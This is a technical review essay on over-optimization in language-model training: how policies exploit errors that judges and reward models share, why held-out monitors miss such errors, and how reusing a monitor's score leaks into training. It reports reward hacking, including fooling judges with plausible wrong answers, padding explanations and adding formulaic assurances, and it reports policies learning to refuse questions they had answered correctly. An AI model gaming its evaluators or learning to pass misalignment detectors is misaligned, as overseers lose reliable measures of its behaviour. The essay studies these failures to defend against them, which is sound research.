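Ignoring the overlap in judges' errors makes differences between policies look more certain than they are. Hossain and colleagues found that, in up to 28% of their comparisons, a difference between two systems was statistically significant only if they treated the judges' errors as independent. An engineer deciding whether a panel's score has really fallen from one checkpoint to the next faces the same problem.

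More elaborate ways of combining the votes did not help much. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy and using a statistical method that estimates each judge's error rate from the votes alone. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. On three of the four datasets, the best single judge beat the whole panel, in one case by 84.2% to 77.7%, but finding that judge requires labels.

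Choosing judges more carefully takes only a modest number of labels, since Kohli's estimate of the effective number of independent judges settled after about 200 to 300 labelled items. The least correlated pair in the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout, had a correlation of 0.16 and was equivalent to 1.72 independent judges, while the average group of three was equivalent to 1.69. Two judges chosen for their different mistakes can provide as much independent information as three chosen at random. However, Kohli identified this pair on the same items used to measure it, so its advantage would probably shrink on new ones.

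## Policies that satisfy every evaluator at once

All nine judges in Kohli's study were wrong together on about one item in twenty, even though nobody had searched for such items. Training does search for responses that the driver scores highly, with each update making such responses more likely. The update doesn't depend on whether other models would also overrate a response. A policy can therefore learn an error that every monitor shares, even if it has no contact with the monitors, because the driver rewards that error.

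Before the policy trains, models fitted to similar data already rely on the same easily learned features, such as length or a confident tone. A policy whose outputs show more of one of these features scores higher with all of the models. The policy tends to exhaust the gains from errors particular to the model it trains against, while shared errors continue to raise the reward.

Suppose that only the driver gives an extra point to responses with a certain ending, while every model adds 0.1 points for each unnecessary sentence. The policy soon uses that ending in every response and can gain nothing more from it, but it can still raise its scores by adding unnecessary sentences. The driver-monitor gap rises to one point and stays there while both scores keep climbing, so the run looks healthy. These numbers are invented, and the outcome depends on them. If the driver's private errors were unlimited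 instead of the shared ones, the gap would keep growing.

### Inputs that mislead separately trained networks

The idea that separate models share brittle features comes from image recognition. An adversarial example is an input altered, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that an example built against one network can also fool a network of the same design trained on other data, networks of other designs, and even other kinds of classifier, such as decision trees. Attackers can therefore train a substitute network, build examples against it and use them on a network they have never examined. In policy training, the driver corresponds to the substitute and the monitor to the unexamined network.

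Adversarial examples transfer between models much better when they only need to produce some wrong label than when they need to produce a particular one. A policy's exploits need to produce a high score, so they might transfer less well. But when a judge only accepts or rejects, there is only one wrong verdict to produce, so this distinction disappears.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) proposed an explanation for why one altered input can mislead several classifiers. Images contain patterns that help to predict the label but that small alterations can change. These patterns belong to the data, so classifiers trained on separate samples from the same source are likely to use the same ones, and an input that manipulates such a pattern misleads them all. The paper cites supporting work by Nakkiran, who built alterations that did not transfer between networks. These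 alterations were useless for training a good classifier, which suggests that they exploited quirks of one network.

If this is right, transfer should weaken when the training data differ. *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems* (2020) found that adversarial examples for classifiers of body-worn sensor data transferred very well between models trained on the same dataset, but poorly between models whose datasets came from different distributions. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) explain transfer by the way networks store concepts. A network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the representations overlap and changing one disturbs others. On their account, models trained on similar data develop similar overlaps.

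Both accounts predict strong transfer between two reward models trained on random halves of the same comparisons. The image results are only suggestive, because an attacker calculates a precise alteration for each image, while a policy changes its general way of writing. But language models share tendencies that a policy could exploit. On the items that all nine of Kohli's judges got wrong, 51% of the mistakes were incorrect "contradiction" labels, although that was the right label for only 16.5% of items.

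### Wrong answers that convince judges outside training

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested transfer with a policy trained on its own verdicts. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answered the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, judged its answers without seeing the correct ones, and trained to prefer the answers it had accepted. Exact checks of the final answers, which were not used in training, measured correctness. Training raised the share of answers that the model accepted from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

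Zhou then had other models, none of which had supplied any reward, judge the policy's wrong answers from before and after training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4B (the driver) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3, 14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Driver, Gemma and Llama unanimously | 43.8% | 55.2% |

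The driver's rate rose by 25.5 points and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's by 24.8, so a monitor of that kind would have shown almost no widening of the gap. Llama's rate rose by only 8.8 points, so the gap would have widened clearly. But a rule that stops the run only when the monitor's score falls would not have stopped it, because Llama's rate still rose.

Zhou explains the pattern with a single shared signal, how plausible an answer looks. Let *s* be the plausibility of a wrong answer and *qᵢ*(*s*) the chance that judge *i* accepts it. If every *qᵢ* rises with *s* and the verdicts are otherwise independent, then

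$$\Pr(\text{all accept}) = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\prod_i q_i(s)\right] \ge \prod_i \mathbb{E}_s\left[q_i(s)\right]$$

If judges from the three families were fully independent, all three would accept 24% of outputs before training (0.651 × 0.764 × 0.480). The observed rate was 44%. Training against any one judge makes outputs more plausible, which raises the acceptance rates of all the others. When Zhou rewarded exact correctness instead, accuracy rose by about three points and the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and true accuracy barely changed.

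The weakness depends more on how the judge evaluates answers than on which model is used. When told to recompute the answer, the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer before using the policy's, it accepted only 1.2%. A monitor that solves the problem itself would therefore avoid most of this shared error, but only on tasks where two answers can be checked for a match. The experiment also used a format that suppressed reasoning, which kept the policy wrong about 80% of the time. This left room for a large overstatement, because the judge can overstate accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers. When the policy reasoned step by step, the overstatement was only 9 to 13 points.

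Exploits seem to transfer less when the judge used in training is weak. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen policies on GSM8K against fixed judges, then gave the wrong answers that had fooled those judges to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Wang scored the rise in the Llama model's acceptance of wrong answers, with 0 as the level before training and 1 as accepting everything. Answers found against the weakest Qwen judge scored 0.05 for one policy and −0.18 for the other, while those found against two stronger Qwen judges scored 0.07 to 0.36.

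A policy may be able to exploit a weak judge's own errors without using the shared ones, while a strong judge may have few errors besides the shared ones. This would fit Goel and colleagues' finding that errors overlap more among accurate models. However, Wang used only one Llama model for this test, and some of the answers counted as wrong against the strongest judge were correct but had been misread by the checking program.

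### Errors that carry over to new prompts

Engineers usually score a policy on prompts it never trained on, so the scores reflect only the habits that generalize. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, used 814 training runs to find out which ones generalize. Two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, learned to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". Saying "I don't know" earned half the reward of an accepted answer.

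A judge's mistakes about single answers hardly carried over to new questions. On training questions, the judge used to train a policy rewarded that policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, this difference, in effect a driver-monitor gap, was 3 points. The policy had memorized the wrongly rewarded answers to specific training questions.

A grader's preference about the form of an answer did carry over to new questions. In all eight runs that tested this, a grader that rewarded long answers made the policy's answers to those questions longer.

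A policy can also learn to refuse a whole kind of question when a judge rejects correct answers to it. Yue and Vance made the judges stricter to teach the policy to abstain. At the strictest setting, a Qwen judge rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. The Llama policy trained against it then refused to answer 98% of the new questions about such capitals that it had previously answered correctly, but it still named the capitals of present-day states. When Yue and Vance set the verdicts on those 12 answers by hand at a milder setting, with nothing else changed, the refusal rate rose from 5% to 90%.

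When a judge from one of four developers rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three judges also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. Policies trained against the majority vote of five judges refused to give 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the former-state capitals they had known. Here the judges' shared error lowered the scores of good answers, and the policies withheld them. Overall accuracy and abstention rates did not reveal the loss.

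The study covers only short factual questions. In one attempt with a different task, deciding when to refuse requests, the judges' rejections did not concentrate on particular categories, so it is unclear how far the result extends.

### A policy trained against four evaluators

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K without showing it or its evaluator the correct answers. The evaluator read each solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it assigned to "yes". At first the policy served as its own evaluator. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as with true labels. Much later in training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising, and the solutions filled with formulaic assurances that they were right.

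The researchers then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the policy itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Because the rewards are logarithms, a high average is hard to reach without general agreement. If three evaluators give "yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the average is −1.16, which is worse than the −0.69 from four evaluators that all give it 50%. The reward rose more smoothly than with one evaluator, but late in training it again kept rising while accuracy declined, and the policy returned to empty patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators scored highly.

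This is a harder test than a monitor normally faces, because all four evaluators supplied reward. The policy was directly rewarded for finding responses that all of them accepted. The result shows that such responses exist and that training can reach them, but not that a policy trained against one evaluator would reach them if the other three were used only for monitoring.

Some evidence suggests that training against a group of evaluators makes a monitor outside the group less reliable. An ensemble gives little reward for exploiting errors that only one member makes, so the exploits that remain are more likely to be shared. Zhou trained a policy against the unanimous verdict of a panel and reports that a held-out judge's scores moved more, though the test used only 128 problems.

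Rentschler and Roberts prevented the collapse by giving the evaluator the correct answers to some of the training prompts. With answers for 10% of the prompts, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it fell only slightly.

### Errors that change the ranking

An error that every evaluator shares does no harm if it doesn't change how the responses rank. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, could test this because their task had an exact measure of quality. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain why an access-control rulebook allowed or blocked a request. Each request had ten features, such as the user's role, and a program worked out which of them determined the decision. The exact reward was high when an explanation cited all of those features and no others.

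The researchers degraded this verifier in seven ways and trained the model against the degraded versions for 150 steps. The exact verifier scored every output without influencing training, as a perfect monitor would. Before training, they measured each version's selection error, the probability that it ranks the worse of two explanations higher. The model's true score started at 0.731. Where the table gives two scores, they come from two runs.

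| Verifier that supplied the reward | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Missing one rule of the rulebook | 0.02–0.04 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Unable to tell some similar features apart | 0.03 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Random misreading of 15% of features | 0.14 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| No penalty for irrelevant features (recall only) | 0.13 | 0.692 |
| Any set of features that settles the decision (sufficiency) | 0.21 | 0.667, 0.639 |
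| Checks only the decision, not the reasons | 0.50 | 0.714 |

The verifiers in the second and third rows gave wrong scores but mostly ranked explanations correctly, and they did little or no harm. When the verifier was missing a rule, its scores finished 0.31 and 0.38 below the true ones, a gap that would look alarming to anyone who tracked only its size. A language model used as a verifier also did no measurable harm in its single run, which ended at 0.865.

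Both over-generous verifiers, recall-only and sufficiency, led the model to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. In one sufficiency run, the verifier's score on held-out cases reached 0.94 while the true score fell to 0.667. The explanations did not get longer, so a length check would have missed the padding. Arunkumar and colleagues estimate that, for the same selection error, over-generous verifiers did 2.3 times as much damage as over-strict ones. They suggest that a generous mistake gives the policy a specific behaviour to learn, whereas a strict one mostly wastes part of the training signal.

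The two over-generous verifiers use different formulas, but neither deducts points for irrelevant features. If one had driven the optimization and the other had been the monitor, both scores would probably have risen as the explanations got worse. The study did not test this pairing.

The sufficiency verifier caused damage in all ten replication runs, which used other models and software, but the damage ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original runs. Five planned attempts to explain the difference failed. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size, and only for this kind of task.

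### Predicting which weakness a policy will exploit

Training can only reinforce a response that the policy sometimes writes. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this into a prediction. They studied 14 known kinds of empty answer, which contain no mathematical work but which some judges mark as correct. For each kind, they calculated its exposure, the number of rewarded responses to expect at each step when training begins:

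$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times \mathrm{FPR}$$

Here *N* is the number of responses per step (256 in their runs), *p* is the share of the starting policy's responses that are of this kind, and FPR is the rate at which the judge accepts them. A kind that the policy writes 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of 3.1. A kind that the policy writes only 0.2% of the time has an exposure of 0.5, even though the judge accepts it 95% of the time.

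Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy on mathematics problems in 36 main runs with seven judges. The policy almost never wrote answers that exploit a judge on its own (19 times in 174,760 responses), so they first fine-tuned it on data that contained such answers at different rates. Exploitation took hold in 12 runs. The kind of answer with the highest exposure was the first to be exploited in all 12, while the kind that the judge accepted most often came first in only 6. They also recorded predictions based on exposure before ten further runs. In four of these, a rule blocked one kind of answer, and the predictions correctly identified the kind that replaced it in three. The other six runs used only two kinds at a low rate, and the predictions were correct in all of them.

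Exposure did not predict which kind of empty answer spread next. In six runs a second kind spread later, and in all six the judge accepted it more often than the first. The training method rewards each response relative to seven others to the same prompt, so once most responses use one exploit, only a more reliable exploit gains an advantage. This supports the idea that continued optimization moves toward the errors a judge makes most consistently, but it doesn't show that other judges make the same errors.

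Exploitation occurred only on problems that the policy could rarely solve. On those problems, an accepted empty answer was often the only success among the eight responses, and it pushed the policy about 2.6 times as hard as on easy problems. A monitor that scores only easy prompts could therefore miss the start of exploitation.

Judges differed greatly in which empty answers they accepted. One small answer-checking judge accepted no kind on more than 0.4% of problems, and a recent 27-billion-parameter model accepted only two kinds, on at most 1.5%. Exploits this crude would probably open a wide gap between the driver and a well-chosen monitor. Engineers could check this in advance by calculating each exploit's exposure under the driver and measuring how often the monitor accepts the same responses, although Lyu and colleagues did not test monitors this way.

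### Which shared errors a policy is likely to reach

The shared errors most likely to matter are those that overrate qualities a policy already shows some of the time and can add to almost any response, such as extra detail, a confident tone or plausible but faulty reasoning. For example, Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles rewarded lists and overlong summaries. A policy can also exploit a shared bias against some type of good answer by no longer giving such answers. Shared mistakes about single facts probably matter less, because policies memorize them without applying them elsewhere. A policy cannot exploit a trick it never writes, even one that would fool every model, until something, perhaps a small amount of contaminated training data, makes the policy write it.

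The evidence is thinnest on whether a policy exploits the driver's private errors before shared ones, because none of these studies followed several held-out monitors through one long run. The policies they trained were also small, most with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the tasks were mainly school mathematics, short factual questions and rulebook decisions. Larger policies may write a wider range of responses at the start of training, which would give them more errors to exploit. In open-ended writing, shared errors may be more common and harder to confirm.

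## What happens when the monitor influences training

A policy can find errors that the monitor shares with the training model even if the monitor has no influence on training. When engineers use the monitor's score to make choices, they also favor policies that the monitor overrates. A monitor therefore stays held out only while nothing about the policy depends on its score. Adding the monitor to the reward breaks this condition completely, and using its score to pick a checkpoint, tune a setting or decide whether to repeat a failed run breaks it to a smaller degree.

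### How the monitor's score leaks

If engineers add the monitor's score to the reward, each update pushes the policy toward responses that the monitor overrates. The policy can then learn the monitor's model-specific errors as well as those of the model already used for training.

Picking a checkpoint by the monitor's score is a weaker form of leakage, since the score only selects among a few existing policies. Suppose *m* checkpoints are equally good, and the monitor's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation *s*. The highest score is then too high by about 1.5*s* on average when *m* is 10 and by 2.5*s* when *m* is 100. With the standard error of 0.1 from the invented run, the highest-scoring of 100 equal checkpoints would seem 0.25 better than the rest, almost as large as the fall of 0.3 at the end of that run.

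Neighboring checkpoints write similar responses, so the monitor's errors on them are usually correlated. If the correlation is *c*, the overstatement from picking the highest-scoring checkpoint is multiplied by √(1 − *c*). With ten checkpoints and a correlation of 0.8, it drops from 1.5*s* to 0.7*s*. The error that all the checkpoints share doesn't affect which one is picked, but it remains in that checkpoint's score.

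Scoring the chosen checkpoint again on fresh prompts removes the part of the overstatement that comes from luck in the prompts and responses, but not the part that comes from the monitor's consistent biases. Measuring those biases requires an anchor, or at least another monitor that wasn't used to choose the checkpoint.

Tuning settings adds more candidates. A team that tries 20 settings and saves ten checkpoints from each has 200 policies to choose from. If they are equally good and the monitor's errors are independent, the monitor will overstate the best-looking one by about 2.7*s*. The chosen setting also carries the monitor's errors into later runs. For example, if a shared error keeps raising the monitor's score and engineers weaken the KL penalty in response, later runs with the weaker penalty will have more room to exploit that error.

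Repeating training until a run passes the monitor's test reveals the least about the monitor, since each run yields only a pass or a fail. *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, compares this with training on the test. In its example, only 10% of a team's training ideas produce an aligned AI, one that pursues what its designers intend. 90% of the aligned AIs and 10% of the others pass the test, and a small change to a failing AI is enough to make it pass.

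If the team penalizes failure during training, the AI will probably learn to pass whether or not it is aligned, so the chance that it is aligned stays near 10%. If the team instead discards every AI that fails and tries another idea, the chance that a passing AI is aligned is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 50\%$$

About 18% of runs pass, so the team needs between five and six runs on average. This assumes that the ideas succeed or fail independently, and a commenter on the post objected that they probably don't. If none of the ideas works, each run still has a 10% chance of passing, so there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten runs passes. A team should therefore report how many runs it discarded along with the one that passed.

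### A holdout that can answer many questions

Counting candidates gives the right correction only when the candidates are fixed in advance. Engineers usually look at one result before deciding what to try next, and the errors can then add up. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) lists hyperparameter tuning and checking a stopping condition as examples of this kind of held-out data reuse.

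They demonstrated the danger with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that were correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out set, more than 25 standard deviations above its true accuracy. Picking the best of 10,000 fixed random classifiers would overstate accuracy by only about four standard deviations. Each attribute fit a little of the held-out set's noise, and these small errors added up across the 500 attributes. A team does something similar when it makes hundreds of small changes to a training recipe and keeps each one that raises the monitor's score.

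The remedy that Dwork and colleagues proposed, Thresholdout, puts an algorithm between the analyst and the held-out data:

1. The analyst submits a quantity, such as a classifier's accuracy, with an estimate of it from the training data.
2. The algorithm computes the same quantity on the held-out data. If the two values differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the training value, so the analyst learns only that they are close.
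3. If they differ by more, the algorithm returns the held-out value with random noise added and deducts one from a budget *B*. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

To answer *m* questions to within τ, with a probability of at most β of any larger error, the held-out set needs a size of

$$n = O\!\left(\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2}\right)\cdot \min\left\{B,\ \sqrt{B \ln\!\left(\ln(m/\beta)/\tau\right)}\right\}$$

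The number of questions appears only inside logarithms, so analysts can ask a huge number as long as few of them count against the budget. However, the constants in the proof are so large that answering 100 questions to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 1.4 million held-out examples, even when *B* is 1. Dwork and colleagues did not intend these constants for direct use. In their own experiment, a threshold of 0.04 and 10,000 examples were enough to prevent the overfitting.

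The theorem allows the first estimate to come from any source, so engineers could use the driver's average score as the estimate and check it against the monitor's average on held-out prompts. Both scores would need to be on the same 0-to-1 scale. Engineers would see the monitor's average only when it differed clearly from the driver's. In a one-sided version, they would see it only when the driver's score was too high.

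This would protect engineers from fitting their choices to one particular set of prompts. The guarantee covers the monitor's average over all prompts from the same source, but not the monitor's own bias or any error it shares with the driver. The prompts must also be sampled independently, so successive turns of one conversation don't qualify. The budget is a practical obstacle, because every check after a real gap opens uses some of it, and it could run out when engineers most need answers.

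Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a simpler method, the Ladder, for machine-learning competitions in which contestants repeatedly submit classifiers and see their scores on hidden labels. The Ladder releases a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats that previous best. With *k* submissions and *n* hidden examples, its worst-case error grows as (log *k* / *n*)^(1/3), while the error on an ordinary leaderboard can grow as √*k*.

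The same rule would suit engineers choosing the best checkpoint, but it hides any fall in the monitor's score, so they could not use it to decide when to stop training based on declines. The protection also disappears if the record is reset with each submission, as *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) showed for contestants who open a new account every time. A team that resets its record for each training run would have the same problem. The paper also estimates that a leaderboard error of 0.01 requires a million held-out examples, and raises the question of whether they would be more useful as training data.

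### Putting the ensemble into the reward

Engineers can also give up the separation on purpose, as Coste and colleagues did with their two cautious rewards. For a prompt *q* and a response *a*, they compared these rewards with the plain average of *k* reward models:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i(q,a), \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i(q,a)$$

$$R_{\text{penalized}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \left(R_i(q,a) - R_{\text{mean}}\right)^2$$

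Here λ is the weight of the variance penalty. The table applies all three formulas to invented scores from five models, with λ = 0.5.

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 3.2, 3.2, 3.2, 3.2, 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Exploits one model | 3.0, 3.1, 2.9, 3.0, 5.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Exploits all models | 3.9, 4.0, 4.1, 4.0, 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.0 |

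The mean ranks the response that exploits one model above the sound answer, while the other two rank it below. All three give the highest reward to the response that exploits every model.

Coste and colleagues tested the formulas in a gold-model experiment like that of Gao and colleagues. A 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In some runs they made 25% of the labels wrong, to imitate disagreement among human annotators. Each ensemble had five reward models of the same size, between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters, trained on the same data with different random seeds. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters.

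Best-of-*n* selection used up to 12,500 responses per prompt, about 8.4 nats of KL divergence. The gold score never declined with the worst-case or variance-penalized rewards, but it declined with the mean when the labels were noisy. All three ensembles had higher final gold scores than single reward models did on average, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rewards reduced over-optimization but did not prevent it by themselves. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of quality. Without an ensemble, preventing it required a KL weight of 0.2, which considerably limited the policy's improvement. The ensemble therefore let the policy move further from its starting point before quality declined.

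Results with human comparisons have been less favorable. Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles improved the policies but still rewarded habits such as overlong summaries. Differences in study design probably explain much of this. Coste and colleagues used the same gold model to label the training data and to judge the policies, so the labels could not systematically favor anything the judge would count as a mistake. If the wrong labels they added were random, those labels favored no particular kind of response, whereas human annotators' mistakes can. Coste and colleagues' experiment shows that cautious rewards work when most of the error is model-specific, but it does not show how often that is true of human data.

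### The same penalty for dynamics models

Researchers had already used this kind of penalty in offline reinforcement learning, which relies on a fixed set of recordings. *MOPO* (2020) trains dynamics models on the recordings, then trains the policy in simulated rollouts with the reward

$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

where *u* estimates how uncertain the dynamics model is about action *a* in state *s*. ME-TRPO's vote only decides when a round of training ends, while this penalty changes the reward at every simulated step. MOReL, another method from 2020, builds a pessimistic version of the simulated environment that discourages the policy from leaving the regions the recordings cover, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

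*MOPO* proves that its policy can do about as well as any policy that stays where *u* is small. The proof requires *u* to be an upper bound on the dynamics model's error. In practice, researchers estimate *u* from an ensemble, which can't guarantee this because the networks may share errors. According to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024), the original version tried only the largest random noise that any network predicted, which doesn't measure disagreement, and work published in 2022 added measures that compare the networks. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines MOPO's approach with PPO to train policies for real robots from recorded data.

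### Choosing between a penalty and a monitor

An ensemble penalty affects every update, so it can discourage an exploit before the policy has learned to use it. A monitor shows a problem only after the policy's responses have changed, and engineers then have to return to an earlier checkpoint. However, the penalty requires every model in the ensemble to score every training response, which multiplies the compute needed for the reward. Monitoring takes much less compute because it scores only a few hundred responses at each checkpoint.

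The variance penalty makes disagreement within the ensemble a poor warning sign. When Coste and colleagues optimized the mean reward with noisy labels, the variance between the five models' scores grew about 2.5 times during training. With the penalty, it grew by only about 20%. The policy had learned to write responses that the models score similarly, either because the responses were good or because the models shared an error. Low variance is therefore weak evidence of quality, and none of the five models can provide a separate check because all of them were used in training.

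Keeping a test out of training isn't always better, as *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the Alignment Forum post, argues. It writes the odds that a passing model is good (the probability that it is good divided by the probability that it is not) as

$$\text{odds}(\text{good} \mid \text{passes}) = \frac{P(\text{passes} \mid \text{good})}{P(\text{passes} \mid \text{bad})} \times \text{odds}(\text{good})$$

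In the earlier example, the fraction is 9 and the odds of a good model are 1 to 9, so a model that passes the held-out test has a 50% chance of being good. Suppose that training on the test makes it worthless, so that the fraction drops to 1, but also raises the share of good models from 10%. The team is better off than if it had held the test back if the share rises to 60%, but worse off if it rises only to 30%. The reply also notes that a team that can do only one run gains little from a held-out test, since it may have to accept a failing model anyway.

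The same reasoning applies to a held-out reward model. If adding it to the ensemble used as the reward would greatly improve the policy, doing so may be worth losing a monitor. But engineers can estimate the improvement only with a measure that stays outside training.

### Keeping one model back

Engineers with several reward models can use most of them in the training reward and hold one out as a monitor. Coste and colleagues found that ensembles of four and five reward models usually performed about equally well, while ensembles of three did noticeably worse. Their results suggest that holding out one of five models would reduce performance only slightly.

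However, the monitor will reveal a smaller share of the remaining error, because averaging reduces only model-specific errors. In the earlier example with mostly model-specific errors, the gap between a single driver and the monitor was 90% of the driver's overstatement. If the reward is the average of four models, a response 2.5 standard deviations above the mean is overstated by 0.71 instead of 1.77, and the gap is 0.49, or 69% of the overstatement. When errors are mostly shared, the gap falls from 10% of the overstatement to under 3%.

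The model held back should therefore be the one least like the others, for example the one built on a different pretrained language model.

### Training the members on separate data

Coste and colleagues gave every reward model all the data because models trained on less data are less accurate. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, made the opposite choice. Their method, PEPO, builds on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy from comparisons without a separate reward model. PEPO splits the comparisons into *L* subsets with none in common and trains one policy on each. It then gives a response *a* to a prompt *x* a probability proportional to

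$$\min_{\ell}\ \tilde{\pi}^{\ell}(a \mid x)\, e^{-\zeta^{\ell}(x)}$$

where π̃^ℓ is the policy trained on subset ℓ and ζ^ℓ(*x*) is a correction that puts the policies on a common scale for that prompt. If one policy would write a response 20% of the time and another only 2% of the time, and the corrections are equal, the response gets the weight of 2%. This is the worst-case reward applied to probabilities.

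There are too many possible responses to add up these weights over all of them, so PEPO draws a response from one of the policies and accepts it with a probability that depends on the lowest weight. If it rejects the response, it draws another. This takes longer when the policies disagree. For their larger experiments, Barla and colleagues used a faster approximation that combines the policies one token at a time.

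Each trained policy's win rate is how often its responses beat those of its starting model on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a language model chooses between two responses. With ordinary DPO, the win rate rose for a few passes through the data and then fell sharply. With PEPO, it rose and leveled off when the data was split into three subsets for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and two subsets for each of two 7-billion-parameter models. Splitting the data further made the results worse on two of these models, because each policy had too little data to learn from.

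At their best points in training, the PEPO policies won 76.1% of comparisons for Llama and 87.2% for Mistral. The better of two other methods designed to prevent over-optimization won 70.7% and 82.8%, with standard errors of 1.2 to 1.6 points. Choosing the best point by the benchmark's own score makes these win rates slightly too high, but the difference between the methods is probably real.

Barla and colleagues also tried stopping DPO when its loss on held-out data was lowest, and this did not select the best checkpoint. A policy with a low held-out loss predicts the recorded preferences well, but the quality of its responses can peak at a different point in training.

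The proof that PEPO avoids over-optimization covers only a finite set of prompts and responses. In that setting, the amount of data PEPO needs depends on how well the comparisons cover the policy it is measured against, whereas for ordinary DPO it depends on how well they cover every possible policy. PEPO also uses all of its data subsets to build the final policy, so a team that wants a monitor has to set aside more comparisons.

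### Retraining on fresh comparisons

Penalties and disjoint subsets both work with comparisons collected before training. Bai and colleagues instead retrained on fresh comparisons of the current policy's responses. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* studied four rounds of this retraining in a gold-model experiment. In each round, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, a 7-billion-parameter gold model chose between them, and a much smaller reward model learned from the choices. A 410-million-parameter policy then trained against the reward model for 6,000 steps. The researchers repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

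The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score narrowed with each round, and the gold score improved, but most of the gains came in the first three rounds. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence from the starting point passed about 200, while in later rounds it stayed positive at that distance. Some over-optimization remained after four rounds, regardless of what the researchers changed. In every round, the distributions of the two models' scores also moved apart again at high KL, which the averages alone did not show.

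Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than training it on only the latest comparisons or a fixed-size sample. Averaging the scores of the reward models from successive rounds added little when the models had 70 million parameters. With 160 million parameters, using either the average or the worst-case score worked nearly as well as pooling the comparisons.

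Restarting from the original policy in every round was the most reliable choice. When the researchers continued from the previous round's policy, it often could not recover from earlier over-optimization, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. A monitor is therefore more valuable when each round continues from the last, because a decline that engineers miss in one round can harm later rounds.

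The study did not include a held-out monitor. If the driver trains on the pooled comparisons, a monitor trained on the same pool would differ from the driver only in its seed. Engineers could instead reserve part of each round's comparisons for the monitor and never move them into the driver's data. Retraining the monitor along with the driver would let it cover the policy's newest behavior, but its scores from different rounds would no longer be comparable unless engineers rescored saved checkpoints with the new monitor.
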